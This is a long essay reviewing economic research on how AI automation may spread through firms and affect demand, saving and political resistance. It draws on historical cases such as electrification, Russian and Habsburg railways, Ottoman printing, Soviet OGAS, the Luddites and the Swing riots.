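So far, most other firms resemble the mills that kept their shafts. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that most organisations still use AI to speed up tasks within procedures designed for people, so a draft finished sooner still waits just as long for approval. They expect large gains only when firms rebuild whole procedures around AI, which they see beginning in programming. The obstacles they identify include data that machines cannot use reliably,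 unclear liability when an AI agent makes a mistake, and managers who would rather improve the existing business than replace it. They all work for Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses and would like its customers to rebuild, but their account fits the survey results.

AI experts also expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2023 survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only in 2116. This 69-year gap is close to the time AT&T needed after it began. The gap is a rough guide at best, because small changes in how such questions are worded can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and AI has improved greatly since the survey.

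The transition to AI may be faster than electrification because AI agents can do some of the work of redesigning a firm, which electric motors could not do for a factory. Agents can rewrite billing software, clean up customer records, draft new procedures and train staff to use them. A firm also needs no new building to adopt AI and can rent it by the month, so most offices face no close equivalent to the cost of scrapping a good factory.

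But agents cannot speed up every part of the process equally. Suppose a hospital would need five years to reorganise around AI, with two spent on software and records and three on negotiations with staff, insurers and regulators. If agents did the technical work ten times as fast, the hospital would still need 3.2 years. That is a useful saving, but most of the remaining time depends on people agreeing to a change that some of them will dislike.

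New firms could avoid much of this by building their procedures around AI from the start. Rothschild and colleagues expect these firms to force older ones to follow, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. But competition does not always speed up automation. Feigenbaum and Gross cite evidence that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install efficient kilns, because each plant sold too little to recover the cost. That problem should be smaller for AI because firms can rent it. New firms are also rare in some of the largest service sectors, such as hospitals, schools and government. Agents will probably shorten the delay most where the work is digital and customers can easily switch suppliers, and least where changes need permission.

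### Telling a delay from a stall

National productivity figures will be slow to show whether the gains from AI are delayed or just small. In 1930, two thirds of AT&T's network still ran by hand, so a company-wide average would have hidden most of what automatic switching could do, even though the effect was visible at once in the cities that had converted. The equivalent today would be to compare firms that have rebuilt their work around AI with similar firms that have only bought it. If the rebuilt firms do better, and their lead grows each year, the weak national figures reflect a delay. If they do no better after several years, other firms have little to gain from reorganising in the same way.

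Data on how many firms are reorganising, and how much they spend on it, would also help distinguish a delay from a stall. If the gains are only delayed, this spending should rise first, and measured productivity should rise later in more and more industries, as it did in the 1920s. If the spending fell while the gains stayed confined to software, that would look more like a stall. Current surveys mostly measure whether firms use AI, and seldom whether they have changed how they work.

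The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4 per cent over the three years to early 2029, a forecast that can be checked. Missing this modest target would not prove a stall, because the J-curve allows for some years of disappointing productivity. But anyone who attributes weak productivity to delay should say when the gains ought to appear, because otherwise no data could count against that explanation.

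## Could automation destroy the spending and saving it depends on?

Firms that have rebuilt their work around AI still need customers, and money to build more machines. Wages now supply much of both, because people spend most of what they earn and save some of the rest. If automation cuts wages faster than other income replaces them, firms could run short of customers or money to invest well before the economy reaches abundance.

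### Layoffs and lost customers

A firm that replaces a worker saves the wage, but most of the worker's lost spending reduces other firms' sales. Economists call this a demand externality. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models it with identical firms in one industry that all foresee how their layoffs will affect sales.

A task costs w with a worker and c with AI, so automating it saves s = w − c. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's goods. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

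ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Firms must also pay to fit AI into their work, and the cost of doing so rises with each further task at a rate k. The N firms share the lost sales equally, so the one that lays off the worker bears only ℓ/N. It goes on automating until the next task would cost more to integrate than the firm itself would gain. Firms that maximised their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop sooner. The shares of tasks they automate are

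competing firms: (s − ℓ/N)/k

cooperating firms: (s − ℓ)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. At a wage of 100 dollars a task, automating a task saves a firm 70 dollars before integration costs and reduces the industry's sales by 35 dollars. If integration costs range from nothing for the easiest task to 100 dollars for the hardest, each firm in a market with very many firms automates 70 per cent of its tasks, twice the 35 per cent that would be best for the firms jointly.

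The extra automation gains the owners nothing. Averaged over all its tasks, a competing firm saves 49 dollars, spends 24.50 on integration and loses 24.50 in sales, so its profit is the same as before anyone had AI. If the firms had all limited their automation together, each would have gained about 6 dollars a task, and workers' total income would have fallen by 24.5 per cent instead of 49. Firms would automate this much even if they foresaw the result, because automating raises a firm's profit whatever the others do. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would save nothing on wages.

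Owners do worst when AI is only moderately cheaper than people. If AI cost 50 dollars a task in this example, firms would automate half their tasks and earn less than they did without it. At 10 dollars, they would automate 90 per cent and earn more than before, though less than if they had all automated less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasise a different effect. When AI produces more per task than a person, it widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would earn them the most. Each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any because they all do the same.

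### Why only a tax closes the gap

Some popular remedies fail in this model because they do not change a firm's incentive to automate one more task. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, adds the same amount to a firm's sales however many people it lays off. A tax on profits also fails, because a firm that keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of profit still gains from any automation that raises its profits.

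Retraining narrows the gap because it raises η. If displaced workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, the industry would lose no sales and the gap would close. If the new jobs paid better, competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that displaced workers will find such jobs soon, since workers who lose their jobs have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Giving workers shares in their firm also helps somewhat, but rivals receive most of what those workers spend. A pact between firms works only if every firm joins, and each would profit by secretly breaking it.

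A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges a firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals. In the example with many firms, the tax is 35 dollars, and each firm then automates 35 per cent of its tasks, as cooperating firms would. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. But it would have to measure each firm's automation, and a tax in one country could push the work abroad.

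This result is narrower than "only a tax" suggests, since the model includes no investment in new capacity and no central bank. In the baseline version, firms also sell everything they make at whatever price clears the market. Weak demand therefore lowers prices but not output, and the calculation of losses leaves out the benefit of lower prices to buyers. The model gives a good reason to think that competing firms may automate too much, but it does not show that the economy would shrink.

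### What owners do with the money

Whether the economy shrinks depends largely on how owners use their higher incomes. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Imas, describes an island with 100 workers and ten owners, each of whom wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and sales reach only 200 units a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

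Imas also works through a less artificial case, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20, and labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 5. Prices fall by 30 per cent, but people already have most of what they want and buy only a little more. Output falls by nearly half if nobody invests the savings. It falls further, to about 37 per cent of its old level, if firms can invest but interest rates cannot fall far enough to make them want to.

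Imas nevertheless thinks that AI will probably not shrink the economy, and I find no model here that contradicts this without extreme assumptions.

Labour's share of income would have to fall very far before weak demand reduced output, and people keep finding new things to want. The price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People's purchases of light didn't rise by as much, but they began spending on other things, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments would probably also act before output fell. Imas expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it.

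Owners' spending supports sales but does little to correct firms' incentive to lay people off. With seven firms and the numbers used above, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks if owners spend nothing in the industry, and 61 per cent if they spend half their profits there. The drop is small because most of that spending goes to rivals.

### When a central bank can turn a slump into a boom

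When owners save more, interest rates can fall until firms borrow the money to invest or owners decide to spend more. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assuming that workers spend all their income and owners save a growing share as they get richer. In their main simulation, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 per cent as machines take over more tasks, and the economy becomes able to produce 10 per cent more.

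If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by about 7 per cent instead. Owners then spend the same total on consumption and investment as before, and in this model that total equals their income. Their income therefore stays the same while their share of the economy rises from 40 to 43 per cent, so the economy must be smaller. Workers receive a smaller share of this smaller total, and their income falls by about 12 per cent.

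If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Firms invest heavily, and output gradually rises by about 10 per cent. Workers consume less at first but eventually more than they did before. An automation tax would reduce that gain in output, so the case for one is weaker where a central bank can maintain full employment.

In the early years, inflation may prevent the central bank from supporting spending enough to maintain full employment. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so full employment requires real wages to fall. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank must then accept either some inflation or some unemployment. The choice is hardest when automation replaces many workers but raises productivity only slightly.

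Once the investment boom ends, weak spending by workers requires lower interest rates than before. Central banks cannot cut rates much below zero, so if rates were already low, they may be unable to cut them enough, in which case unemployment persists. Fornaro and Wolf show this in a model where the real rate on safe bonds starts at about half a per cent and cannot fall below zero. That limit is stricter than the one central banks actually face, because with 2 per cent inflation they could bring the real rate down to about minus 2 per cent.

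They suggest that governments subsidise wages, which would lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. At full employment the subsidy would also push up interest rates and reduce investment, so its timing matters. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. Imas is less confident that low interest rates would help, because cheap loans do little if owners see nothing worth building. The disagreement is mostly about whether an automated economy would offer enough profitable investments.

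### Wages as a source of saving

The opposite problem arises in other models, where people save too little to pay for machines. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012), people do unskilled work when young and save half their wages to buy machines and skills. When old, they live on the returns and leave nothing to their children. Better machines raise those returns but lower young people's wages, so the young save less and the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills.

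In their example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young worker's wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |

Output nearly triples and then loses most of the gain, ending 25 per cent above its starting level. Only the generation that is old when the machines improve is better off. The "misery" of later generations comes in youth. The figures imply that they consume about 1.0 when young, down from 2.6, but 20.6 when old, up from 13.0. Their total lifetime consumption rises, but Sachs and Kotlikoff's formula for wellbeing rates them as worse off because it gives great weight to poverty in youth.

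They also show that a government could make every generation better off by taking about a fifth of the machines from the generation that received the windfall, keeping them in public ownership and paying the returns to the young.

In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs moved the competition from machines to software. Code keeps working after it is written, so young programmers compete with code left by programmers who have retired or died. As Imas recounts, when the share of code that survives into the next period goes from zero to 70 per cent, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent. Unlike output in the 2012 example, it then falls below its starting level, ending 4.2 per cent lower, as wages drop by 25 per cent and the stock of physical capital by 65 per cent.

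With a much higher saving rate, the same change makes people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, also found that harm is more likely when saving is low. They found that a large improvement in robots can help future generations where a small one hurts them.

Whether the old leave anything behind matters just as much. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, criticises the standard task-based models for assuming that households care about their descendants and pass wealth on to them. He sees little evidence of this in rich countries. But the saving models assume the old leave nothing, when even unplanned inheritances would give the young some capital.

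### When machines can pay for more machines

An economy could escape its dependence on workers' savings altogether. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call the point at which it does so "breakaway". They divide income between human labour, physical capital and "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's job but that people can own and build more of. The breakaway surplus is

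B = σᴷYᴷ + σᴬYᴬ − T

Yᴷ and Yᴬ are the incomes earned by physical capital and artificial labour, and σᴷ and σᴬ are the fractions of those incomes that owners save. T is the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep extending automation. Breakaway occurs once B is no longer negative.

Before that point, automation can undermine its own funding. Suppose an economy earns 100 a year, of which 40 goes to owners and 60 to workers, and automation needs 15 of investment a year. If owners save 25 per cent of their income and workers save 10 per cent, total saving is 16, but owners supply only 10 of it, so automation depends on workers for the other 5 it needs. If automation then shifts 25 of income from workers to owners, owners save 16.25 and can fund all the investment themselves.

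If owners save only 10 per cent and workers 20 per cent, total saving again starts at 16. After the same shift it falls to 13.5, and further automation runs short of money. So when total income holds steady, automation reduces the saving that finances it only if owners save less than workers. If they don't, a shortfall would require output to fall or the cost of further automation to rise, and that cost may well rise. In the basic version of Edhan and Hellman's model, automating another 1 per cent of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90 per cent of them as when they do half, unless the pace slows.

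Breakaway does not require full automation, and an almost fully automated economy may still need workers' savings. Breakaway can happen even while automation lowers output, if enough income moves to owners who save. It can also occur with rising or falling wages, because the effect of more artificial labour on wages depends on how easily it replaces people. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway, and they assume that saving rates do not change with incomes or interest rates.

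### Which shortage is more likely?

Spending collapses if owners save too much and nobody invests the money, while finance runs out if they consume too much. Existing evidence makes weak spending the more plausible danger, at least in the United States, where the richest tenth own most of the capital and the very rich save a large part of their income. Weak spending is also easier to correct, because a central bank or government can act within months. It would cause lasting stagnation only if interest rates stayed at their floor and governments did little for years.

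Evidence up to late 2026 does not clearly show either effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and to more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, over half of which employers blamed mainly on AI. Those technology layoffs equal less than 0.1 per cent of the American workforce. Few executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw any effect on jobs, which also suggests that the effect has been small. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that job losses have so far been too small to test their model. They would look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, such as customer support.

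Strong investment now does not rule out a later slump. Fornaro and Wolf note that American spending on AI is rising very rapidly, which does not look like a shortage of finance, but their model produces an investment boom before demand weakens. Interest rates could eventually help to distinguish weak spending, which pushes them down, from scarce saving, which pushes up the return on capital. The effect of scarce saving would take much longer to appear, since each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years.

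## When do rulers block a technology that would make their country richer?

Most governments would correct weak spending or scarce saving if they could, but some have held back a new technology on purpose. This is puzzling because a ruler who takes a share of what people produce should want them to produce more. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856. The Habsburg empire had 1,357, and Russia, far larger than any of the others, had 501.

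*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the emperors of Austria and Russia feared losing power more than they wanted revenue.

### Losing money and losing power

An older explanation is that vested interests block new technology. In 1982 the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies accumulate lobbies, cartels and unions that resist change to protect their members' incomes. He argued that Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because the war had destroyed theirs. Joel Mokyr's history of technology, *The Lever of Riches* (1990), describes skilled artisans who tried to keep out new machines. In 1996 Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull modelled an economy in which people whose skills suit only one technology oppose the next one. In their model, the economy can stagnate even when a better technology is available.

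Acemoglu and Robinson call such people economic losers and doubt that they explain much. Economic losers have seldom stopped a major change. The Luddites, English weavers who smashed textile machines, failed to. A group strong enough to ban a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the winners. The exception is a group that would lose its power along with its income. Acemoglu and Robinson call the members of such a group political losers.

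Their first model has a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

(q − s)T + Π − sF > C

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power if it blocks the rival, and s is its chance if it doesn't. T is the income that comes from power itself, Π is the monopoly profit, F is the most it could raise by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking. Suppose T is 20, Π is 10, F is 15 and C is 2. A monopolist that is sure to stay in power either way lets the rival in, because it gives up 10 in profit but collects 15 in tax. If q is 90 per cent and s is 60 per cent, the left side is 7, which is more than the cost of blocking, so the monopolist blocks. It would lose its monopoly profit by admitting the rival in both cases, so only the threat to its power explains the different decision.

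This depends on the monopolist being able to tax the rival. If F were zero, even a perfectly secure monopolist would block the technology. For this reason, Acemoglu (2025) gives economic losers more weight in his *Nobel Lecture*, and says that an elite that cannot easily tax new wealth may resist a technology just to protect its income.

### Why nobody can buy the losers off

Since the new technology makes the country richer, the winners could offer the old rulers a generous pension to step aside. But once the winners hold power, the old rulers can no longer force them to keep paying. The old rulers foresee this and refuse the deal, even if the offer is sincere and both sides would gain from it.

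A promise is more believable if the old elite keeps enough power to enforce it, for example through a chamber of parliament that can veto new laws. A country's constitution can therefore affect whether it gets railways.

### The ruler's choice

In a fuller model, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, consider a ruler who takes a fixed share of output and can adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. The ruler adopts it if

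α · P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

P keeps the number in brackets between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. The left bracket gives the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting the technology, and the right bracket gives the chance after blocking it. μ is the ruler's advantage from already being in office. γ is 1 if the technology erodes none of that advantage, and lower the more it erodes. The term α − 1 reflects that people are readier to replace a ruler who withholds a technology that a successor would bring in.

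Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and γ is 3:

| Advantage in office (μ) | Chance of survival if the ruler adopts | Chance if the ruler blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 | Adopt |

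Rulers block such a technology when they have a position worth protecting and a real chance of losing it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow's point that a monopolist gains less from innovating than a newcomer because the new profits partly replace its existing ones. Very secure rulers adopt the technology because the extra income outweighs the small risk of losing power. Rulers with no advantage over rivals also adopt it, because blocking it would make their defeat more likely.

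A technology can weaken a ruler by enriching rivals, as factories enriched manufacturers. It may also make the ruler's knowledge of the country out of date. Suppose a king has 100 regiments and knows that two of his ten provinces are rebellious, so he sends 50 to each. If industry changes which provinces are rebellious, he no longer knows where to send his army and has to station ten regiments in every province. Finally, a ruler who rose to power because he suited the old order may be poorly suited to the one the technology creates.

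Acemoglu and Robinson also extend the model to include income from power that does not grow with technology, such as what a landowner gets from serfs. Rulers with more of this income are more likely to block new technology. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it raises the gains from industry.

A foreign threat can also change the decision. Suppose a foreign army has a 50 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler if the country doesn't adopt the technology, and a 45 per cent chance if it does. For the ruler whose μ is 0.1, adopting is now worth 0.363 and blocking 0.35, so this ruler adopts. The ruler whose μ is 0.2 still blocks.

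### Railways and revolution

Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 amid a failed revolt by army officers. His finance minister, Kankrin, rejected plans for railways because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel". Officials also feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities. Nicholas slowed railways but did not stop them, and the line he built from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the empire got its first one only after he died in 1835. The Habsburg official Friedrich von Gentz, whom Acemoglu quotes in his lecture, said the government did not want the masses to become well-off and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

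Both governments changed course after a shock. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and Alexander II then freed the serfs, reformed the courts and built railways on a large scale. In the Habsburg empire, the revolution of 1848 had a similar effect. Their old fears were reasonable, at least in Russia, where industrial growth created a new working class that went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

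British landowners controlled parliament and could expect industry to draw workers off the land and raise wages, yet they did not resist industrialization. Acemoglu and Robinson think they felt safe because the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906 and they conceded the vote to other groups in stages over half a century. Many also had money in trade, and serfdom had long disappeared.

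Before 1848, Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east of the country, partly because they feared socialism. They became more favourable after allying with industrialists in the coalition of "iron and rye". After 1871 Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in Germany's federal council, enough for its elite to stop most laws it disliked, and the Junkers later obtained tariffs that protected their crops. The United States is the model's example of strong political competition. In the 1828 presidential election, 56 per cent of adult white men voted, and politicians who depended on those voters gave railways large subsidies.

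Japan is the best example of a foreign threat pushing rulers to industrialize. The Tokugawa government had almost closed the country to foreign trade, but Britain's defeat of China in 1842 and the arrival of American warships in Tokyo Bay in 1853 convinced Japanese leaders that backwardness was dangerous. The government that took over in 1868 left much of industry to a few wealthy families, which it supervised closely. It adopted a constitution on the Prussian model, with an upper house mostly for the ruling elite, although the samurai lost their old privileges.

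These cases fit the theory, but so would many other outcomes. Nobody has measured μ or γ for these countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson infer them from histories whose outcomes they already know. For example, Ottoman and Chinese rulers seemed highly secure but still resisted industry. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that these rulers had more to fear from change than others did, or that they were less secure than they looked. They say their explanation of why Russia and Austria-Hungary differed from Britain and Germany is speculative.

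Britain, where landowners lost income but kept power, would be the best test against the theory of vested interests if the losses had come earlier. Real land rents rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s, so industry was not yet costing landowners much in the decades when they might have stopped it. Russian and Habsburg landowners risked both income and power, so their behaviour is consistent with either theory. Officials at the time wrote far more about revolution than about rents, which is better evidence than the comparison between countries.

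### Did the sultans ban printing?

The Ottoman government first gave official support to printing in Turkish, then written in Arabic characters, in the late 1720s, almost three centuries after the invention of the printing press in Europe. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the delay by its effect on the sultan's revenue:

revenue = β(θ) · S(θ)

S is what the economy produces, θ is how widely the ruler lets people use the technology, and β is the share of output that the ruler can collect, which depends on whether people accept the ruler's right to tax them. If printing doubled output but cut β from 20 per cent to 8, revenue would fall by a fifth. The ruler would then do better to restrict or forbid printing, even with no risk of losing the throne.

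Religious scholars did much to make people accept the sultan's taxes. Preachers named him in the Friday sermon, and in the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that a tithe could lawfully reach half the crop. The scholars drew their authority from teaching texts in person, and cheap books would have undermined it.

This account can explain why the same government welcomed guns, which strengthened the soldiers who helped to collect taxes. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the delay, since the sultans let Jewish immigrants print in Hebrew from 1493 and Armenians print in their own alphabet from the 1560s. In Europe, universities had already ended the Church's control of book production, and kings relied on the Church less. Vested interests resisted the press there too, but the scribes' guild in Paris delayed it by only 20 years. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the sultans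 relented once corruption had damaged the religious hierarchy's reputation and local notables could support them instead.

It is unclear, however, whether there was a ban. Many histories mention decrees from 1485 and 1515, the second of which supposedly threatened printers with death, but nobody has found either. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this but still infer some severe restriction, for two reasons. The later permission said that printing would be "unveiled like a bride", and every book in Arabic script printed before the eighteenth century and found in the empire came from abroad.

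*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the historian Kathryn Schwartz, traces the story of an Ottoman ban on printing back to early modern Europe. In a summary that the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) reprints, she argues that the surviving sources do not support the story. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because the question assumes that printing should have transformed their society as it did Europe's.

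*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) adds that religious scholars helped run the official press. The chief jurist appointed three judges to check its books for errors, and scholars revived the press several times after its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in 1747. This weakens the view that scholars were naturally opposed to print, although it is little evidence of what scholars thought in 1500.

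Weak demand is another possible explanation. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes Müteferrika's press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it. Istanbul's Turkish presses produced only 33 books in the eighteenth century, far fewer than one would expect if a ban had been holding back eager readers. But the government licensed only selected printers and excluded religious books, probably the most popular kind, until 1802. The case shows how a sultan could have gained from suppressing print, but it is too uncertain to be good evidence that one did.

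### A computer network for the Soviet economy

In the Soviet Union, resistance came from inside the government. In 1959 the military engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed linking computers in factories and government offices so that planners could use them to manage the economy, but he did not win Nikita Khrushchev's support. From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, head of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, promoted a more ambitious national network called OGAS. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the leadership denied the project the funding it needed in 1970. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) calls the outcome a partial rejection.

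The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure of Soviet plans for a national computer network to "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions", according to the MIT Press Bookstore's description of his book. A ministry that controlled its own figures could bargain for easier targets and more money, and a common network would have exposed it. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch 2008) follows the proposals through the many party and government agencies that kept revising them. Reformers hoped to use computers to change how the government worked, but officials decided what the computers would be used for.

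OGAS also faced technical obstacles. Soviet computers were scarce and often incompatible, and the telephone network was poor at carrying data. Even a perfect network would have relied on reports from factory managers, who had reasons to falsify them. These problems mostly affect whether OGAS would have worked, while the rivalry between ministries helps explain why nobody built it as planned. If it would not have worked, it is not an example of rulers blocking a technology that would have made their country richer.

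OGAS also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly. Soviet leaders in 1970 were secure at home and had a powerful rival abroad, so the model suggests they would have adopted it. Olson's account of vested interests explains the outcome better. A ministry can have enough influence to stop a project but no power to tax the gains from it, which weakens the argument that whoever can block a technology would rather tax it.

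### What the theory implies for AI

In his December 2024 lecture, Acemoglu compares AI with colonialism and industrialisation. He calls these critical junctures, meaning times when small differences between countries' institutions can grow into large ones. He is more concerned with how firms use AI, and does not forecast which governments will block it. If firms replace people with AI that does the work worse, output could fall along with wages, whereas AI that makes workers more productive could raise both. Blocking some uses of AI would therefore not always make a country poorer. The danger of replacing people too early has probably shrunk since the lecture, because AI has become much better at many kinds of work.

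The lecture also contains a simple formula for an elite that is deciding whether to allow a new technology. The elite blocks it if δ, the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, is greater than

δ* = (u_A − u_C) / (p(u_A − u_B))

In a simple example, an elite earns 10 a year if it blocks a new technology, 12 if it allows the technology and keeps power, and 4 if it allows the technology and loses power. If allowing it carries a 30 per cent risk of losing power, the elite blocks when it values next year's income at more than about 83 per cent of this year's. A more patient elite is more likely to block because the extra income starts at once, while a loss of power would last indefinitely.

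Elites can also adopt a new technology in a form that is safer for them. Acemoglu mentions that they can increase surveillance or take over new economic roles themselves, as Egyptian generals did when they became business owners. Suppose a controlled version of the technology pays 11 a year and cuts the risk of losing power to 5 per cent. The patient elite would then prefer it to both a ban and free adoption. For AI, this kind of control seems more likely than a ban, because a government can permit AI in factories and hospitals while restricting what chatbots tell people about politics. Railways are harder to control this way because a line that carries grain can also carry revolutionaries.

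On this theory, secure authoritarian governments are likely to welcome AI, although they may use it less inventively. Acemoglu cites his research with Yang and Zhou, which found that academics at Chinese universities distort their choice of topics to please deans and party officials. Less secure governments have more reason to restrict AI, unless they fear falling behind a foreign rival. That fear is strong where governments expect AI to affect military strength, as the American and Chinese governments do.

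Rulers also have less reason to block a technology when its gains are large. In the basic model of 2002, a ruler with any advantage in office survives adoption at least half the time, so a technology that doubled output would always be worth adopting. This stops being true if much of the ruler's income comes from power itself and does not grow with the economy. AI may also threaten rulers less than factories did. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, while AI could reduce the number of people employers and armies need.

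The prediction for democracies is less certain. The model assumes that every citizen produces more with the new technology and keeps a fixed share of that output, so voters punish a government that blocks it. This assumption may not hold for AI. If many voters expected to lose their wages to AI, strong political competition could push a government to restrict it.

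## Can workers, professions or voters stop automation?

Most workers threatened by early machines could not vote, so they petitioned, bargained and sometimes broke the machines. The best known were the Luddites, English textile workers whose attacks began in 1811. They were named after Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice said to have smashed his knitting frame with a hammer.

Randall (2006) shows in *'Engines of Mischief'* that Luddism was several local protests under one name. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks started, the knitters mostly worked at home on rented frames and earned a set price per piece. They objected to a new use of the wide frame, not to machines as such. The wide frame had long been used to make other goods without dispute, but merchants called hosiers had begun to use it for flat cloth that people with little training could make, and that could then be cut and sewn into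 cheap stockings. The knitters said these "cut-ups" cheated buyers and lowered their own pay. In Yorkshire, the main targets were shearing frames, which finished woollen cloth, while Luddites around Manchester threatened steam looms.

Workers broke stocking frames partly to bargain. On 11 March 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd broke fifty frames in the nearby village of Arnold. Two weeks later the hosiers condemned the attacks but recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held through the summer. Then trade worsened, more hosiers turned to wide frames, and the attacks resumed.

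The government eventually sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* recounts that the authorities hanged 17 men after a special court sat at York in January 1813. By then the main wave had passed, partly because the economy had improved, though scattered attacks continued until 1816. The knitters also tried to get Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in 1812.

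### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers rioted in much larger numbers in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain from the husk, by hand had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The Swing riots, named after the "Captain Swing" signature on threatening letters, began in Kent in August and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army restored order, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though only 19 people were executed.

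Bad harvests, low poor relief and news of revolution in France all contributed to the riots, so it is hard to know how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 60 regional newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines from official farming surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

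That comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they also had fewer riots. Soil had no clear relation to unrest before the machines spread, which makes it more likely that soil affected the riots through the machines.

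By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements for threshers had appeared in only 36 of them. If roughly one machine in nine was recorded, each actual machine would account for about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect given that the average parish had 0.3.

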